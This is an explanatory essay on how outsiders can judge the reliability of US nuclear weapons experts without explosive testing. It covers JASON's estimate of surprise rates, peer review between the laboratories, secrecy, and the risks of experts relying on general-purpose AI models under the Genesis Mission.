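Eardley and colleagues, the JASON panel, considered how a member of Congress, who can't check the physics, may fairly ask the experts, "Why should we believe what you say?" NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. By 2005 there had been two fatal crashes in little more than 100 flights, which would have had less than a one in a million chance of happening if NASA's figure had been right. The panel pointed out that NASA's experts had known of these risks and had chosen to ignore them.

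For the nuclear experts, the panel proposed a measure that didn't depend on their own opinion of themselves. Before each US test, the people who planned it had some expectation of the result. The panel wanted to count the tests that confounded them, either because the explosion was not the size they expected or because they got a nuclear explosion when they expected none. Its estimate was

$$f = \frac{24}{1200} = 0.02$$

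The 1,200 is a round figure for all US tests since 1945, and the official count of 1,054 would raise the result only to 2.3%. The 24 came from informal conversations with people from the laboratories, and the panel admitted it had not gone through the records. It suggested that a historian who was neither a weapons designer nor an NNSA employee do the count properly, and that the government publish the answer.

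There is some evidence for the method. The panel thought that the same approach, applied to the history of space launches, might have put the Shuttle's risk as high as 10%. The actual rate of fatal crashes was between 1 and 2%, so that estimate would have been five to ten times too high, but NASA's own estimate was too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

But the figure of 24 deserves little weight until somebody counts the surprises. The result depends more on how a surprise is defined than on chance. A historian who counted every result 20% away from the prediction would find more surprises than one who drew the line at 50%, while random variation of about five either way would only put the result between 1.6% and 2.4%. People also remember spectacular failures better than dull ones, and the panel was asking employees about the reliability of their own laboratories.

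The panel considered 2% acceptable because it was smaller than the uncertainty about the systems that deliver the weapons and carry the orders to use them. This comparison overlooks the difference between the 2009 committee's Scenarios A and B. If one missile breaks down, the next may still work, but if the experts have misjudged a warhead, every copy of it may have the same fault. In 2007 GAO counted nine types of weapon in the stockpile. If the experts had an independent 2% chance of being wrong about each type, the chance of their being wrong about at least one would be

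$$1 - 0.98^9 \approx 0.17$$

This figure is probably too high. The panel noted that some of the old tests were meant to explore uncertainties, and that the laboratories had tested and analysed the current weapons more carefully than earlier generations. Still, a 2% error rate is less comforting when each error affects a whole class of weapon.

The old record may also no longer apply, because it belongs to people who took part in about 22 tests a year and soon found out when they were wrong. In Talking Policy's podcast *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2026), the Los Alamos director Thom Mason said that over half of the laboratory's staff had been there for less than five years, though some had arrived with experience from elsewhere. He also said that the laboratories used to extend the life of old weapons by reusing components, but now build new components and are designing a new warhead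 for the Navy. The panel thought 2% was too high because the weapons in the stockpile had been through so much testing, but that reason doesn't cover a warhead that nobody has tested.

### Laboratories that check each other

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a nuclear test as, in some sense, the ultimate peer review of a design. Without tests, the laboratories depend much more on experts reviewing each other's work.

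US law requires much of this checking. The statute, available on GovInfo, requires each nuclear weapons laboratory's red team to include experts from the other two laboratories. Separate teams make independent evaluations, with access to all the underground test data, and do their own calculations and experiments. In an article for staff, a director of Los Alamos National Laboratory described briefings from both groups in a single summer.

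GAO explained in 2007 that the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the directors' annual reports to the President unaltered, and the President must forward them to Congress. Each report must state whether a nuclear test is necessary, summarise the red team's findings, and identify any test that might be valuable even if it isn't necessary. These rules are a sensible precaution against what happened at NASA, because nobody between a laboratory director and the President can tone down a warning. They don't help if the director never hears about the problem or doesn't believe it.

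The reviewers are less independent than they appear on paper. Laboratory directors appoint the red teams that review their laboratories' work, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Stockpile Annual Assessment* (2021). GAO found that members of the outside panel that advises Strategic Command had generally retired from the laboratories or the military, or had held positions with major defence contractors. Few others would have the necessary knowledge, but people who learned the subject in the same few places are likely to miss the same problems.

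The 2015 National Academies study also found gaps in the review process. Livermore and Los Alamos had no written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do about its findings, except for major reviews such as those for the annual assessment. Sandia did have useful guidance. The committee was also "deeply concerned" that since 1992 the country had held no full competition between rival designs for the nuclear part of a warhead. A competition gives each laboratory a strong reason to look for faults in the other's work.

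Outsiders can't easily tell how many errors these reviews catch. The reviews must catch some, since the laboratories changed one component after QMU showed that its margin was too small, but published accounts mostly describe who reviews whom. Outsiders also can't learn much from the directors' repeated conclusion that the weapons need no explosive test, since one would expect that conclusion both if the weapons work and if the reviews were missing a serious fault.

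Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and software engineers have used it on reviewers. Suppose two teams separately inspect a car engine. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the faults that the first team found, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which puts the total at

$$\frac{12\times 10}{6} = 20$$

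Together the teams have found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. A laboratory could estimate its own remaining faults in the same way if it recorded what its red team and its independent reviewers each found, as long as the two groups had worked separately and didn't tend to notice the same things.

### What secrecy leaves for outsiders

The government has good reasons to keep weapon data secret, but secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to check the experts. Reviewers need security clearances and depend heavily on what the laboratories show them. Eardley and colleagues praised the briefings they received from Los Alamos and Livermore, but Sandia gave them none. Their report had a classified appendix, and the government at first restricted even the unclassified part to the Defense Department, NNSA and its laboratories.

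There also seem to be few qualified outsiders. One member of the JASON panel had sat on the Livermore advisory committee whose 1997 report anticipated QMU. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the 2015 study included comments from Richard Garwin and Roy Schwitters, who had both contributed to JASON's report a decade earlier. Their experience makes them valuable reviewers, but it also means that some of the outside opinions on the laboratories come from the same people.

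The public can ask questions but can't see the evidence. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that follows Livermore's work, argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that the laboratory's part in a new federal AI programme deserves close public attention. Livermore, Los Alamos and the Department of Energy's headquarters did not reply to a journalist's questions about the programme, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

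Appointing a historian, as JASON proposed, would be a good way around the problem. With a security clearance, the historian could read the secret files and publish a single number, along with the rule used to decide what counted as a surprise. More than twenty years later, there is no public sign that anyone has done this.

### General-purpose AI joins the experts

A surrogate replaces a calculation, and an expert then judges the result. Since 2025 the laboratories have also adopted general-purpose AI models, which can read documents, write programs and reason about problems in words. These models help with the judging.

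Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share Venado, which is on a classified network. Its planned uses included research on how plutonium ages. The laboratory added that the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models regularly for "hundreds of applications". In October The Washington Times (2025) reported that David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's warhead programmes, expected AI to become "an indispensable tool".

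In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme led by the Department of Energy that applies AI to research. The department published 26 challenges for the programme in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026), and Scientific American counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security. By October the programme had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

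One of its aims is to use AI to search the department's archive of old experiments and weapons tests, some of which is in handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film. This could improve expert judgement a good deal. Herbert Lin, who doubts that AI can create new facts, told Scientific American that there was "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody had found. The search could even produce a first list of surprising tests for the historian to check.

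Other aims would leave the experts less to judge. A later list of challenges, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, promises "human-supervised" AI and says that weapon professionals will stay responsible for "high-consequence technical judgment". It also describes a materials development system that would give scientists "only the best options" to review and greatly reduce the need for extensive qualification tests. Scientists who see only a shortlist can reject bad options on it, but can't notice good ones that the system wrongly left out. Fewer qualification tests would also give them fewer chances to discover the system's errors.

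Many specialists worry less about these uses than about AI in decisions to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, universities, industry and think tanks. Participants thought that AI in research and development might be less risky than AI that advises commanders. This seems right about the speed of the harm, since an error in research can't start a war in minutes. But it can go unnoticed in an assessment for years and affect every copy of a weapon. Participants also said that testing lagged behind the development of new uses. One policy option in the summary is a special testing regime that would measure how well people and AI perform together, as well as how well the AI performs alone.

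### Will the experts stay expert?

Mason, whose laboratory runs the OpenAI models, expects AI to be a "very capable assistant" and wants people to make the final judgements. He thinks the laboratories are well prepared for its mistakes because they have long checked their simulations against experiments. The harder question, he thinks, is how people will develop good judgement if an assistant can do all the exercises they used to learn from.

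No one seems to have published a measurement of whether weapons scientists have lost skill, or trust AI too readily, since these models arrived, so this remains a worry. It would be early to see such an effect, and the laboratories would have little reason to publish it.

If experts lose skill by relying on an AI assistant, the loss could cancel the assistant's benefit. Suppose an expert working alone makes a serious error in 2% of analyses. An AI assistant makes one in 5%, but the expert checks its work and catches four errors out of five, so only 1% get through, half the expert's own rate. If years of relying on the assistant leave the expert able to catch only two errors out of five, 3% get through, and the laboratory would have done better without it. Measuring the assistant's accuracy alone would not reveal this change, because its error rate is 5% in both cases.

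Reviews between laboratories could also become less effective if the reviewers use the same AI model. In the engine example, two teams found 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common. Suppose both teams use a model that draws their attention to the same things. Each finds as many faults as before, but 9 of them are the same, so together they find only 13 of the 20 faults. The ecologists' formula gives $12\times 10/9 \approx 13$ as the total, so it looks as if they have found everything. This could happen because researchers at all three laboratories can use the models on Venado. Red teams could easily reduce the risk by doing their first review without AI, or with a model from a different developer.

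Planning for the experts is less complete than planning for their equipment. A 2024 NNSA plan ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities over 20 years, but the agency did not fully assess how much it needed to spend on scientific staff, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). GAO recommended that it do so, and NNSA outlined steps it would take.

### Testing the experts on old tests

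The laboratories could greatly narrow the disagreement over expert judgement by testing how good that judgement is. Fitting a simulation to an old test doesn't do this, because it mainly shows how well a modeller can explain a known result, not how well anyone could have predicted it.

New designers haven't seen the results of most old tests, so the laboratories could hold back a random set and ask designers to predict the results, some with AI and some without. The laboratories would then count the surprises by the same rule the historian used for the original predictions. With 60 tests, a group with a 2% error rate would have only about a 3% chance of more than three surprises, and a group with a 10% error rate would have about a 14% chance of three or fewer. The exercise would usually catch a large decline in skill, but couldn't distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

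The laboratories would have to choose the tests soon. JASON wanted them to train new designers on a database of failed and surprising tests, and Genesis plans to give AI access to the whole archive. Both are good ideas, but designers and models can't be fairly tested on results they have already seen. Modellers have also calibrated the simulators on some of the old tests, which would make the designers' predictions look better than they are.

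Old tests can't show how well anyone judges a new design or an ageing part. To check that, the designers could register forecast ranges for the experiments that the laboratories still run, as the ignition team could for its shots. Several years of such predictions would show whether results fall inside the experts' ranges as often as the experts expect, and whether AI makes the ranges better or only narrower. If the new designers matched the veterans' record on old tests and their ranges proved reliable on new experiments, the sceptics would have to explain why the same people would be much worse at judging a complete weapon. If they did badly on either, the laboratories would know before relying on their judgement of an untested warhead.
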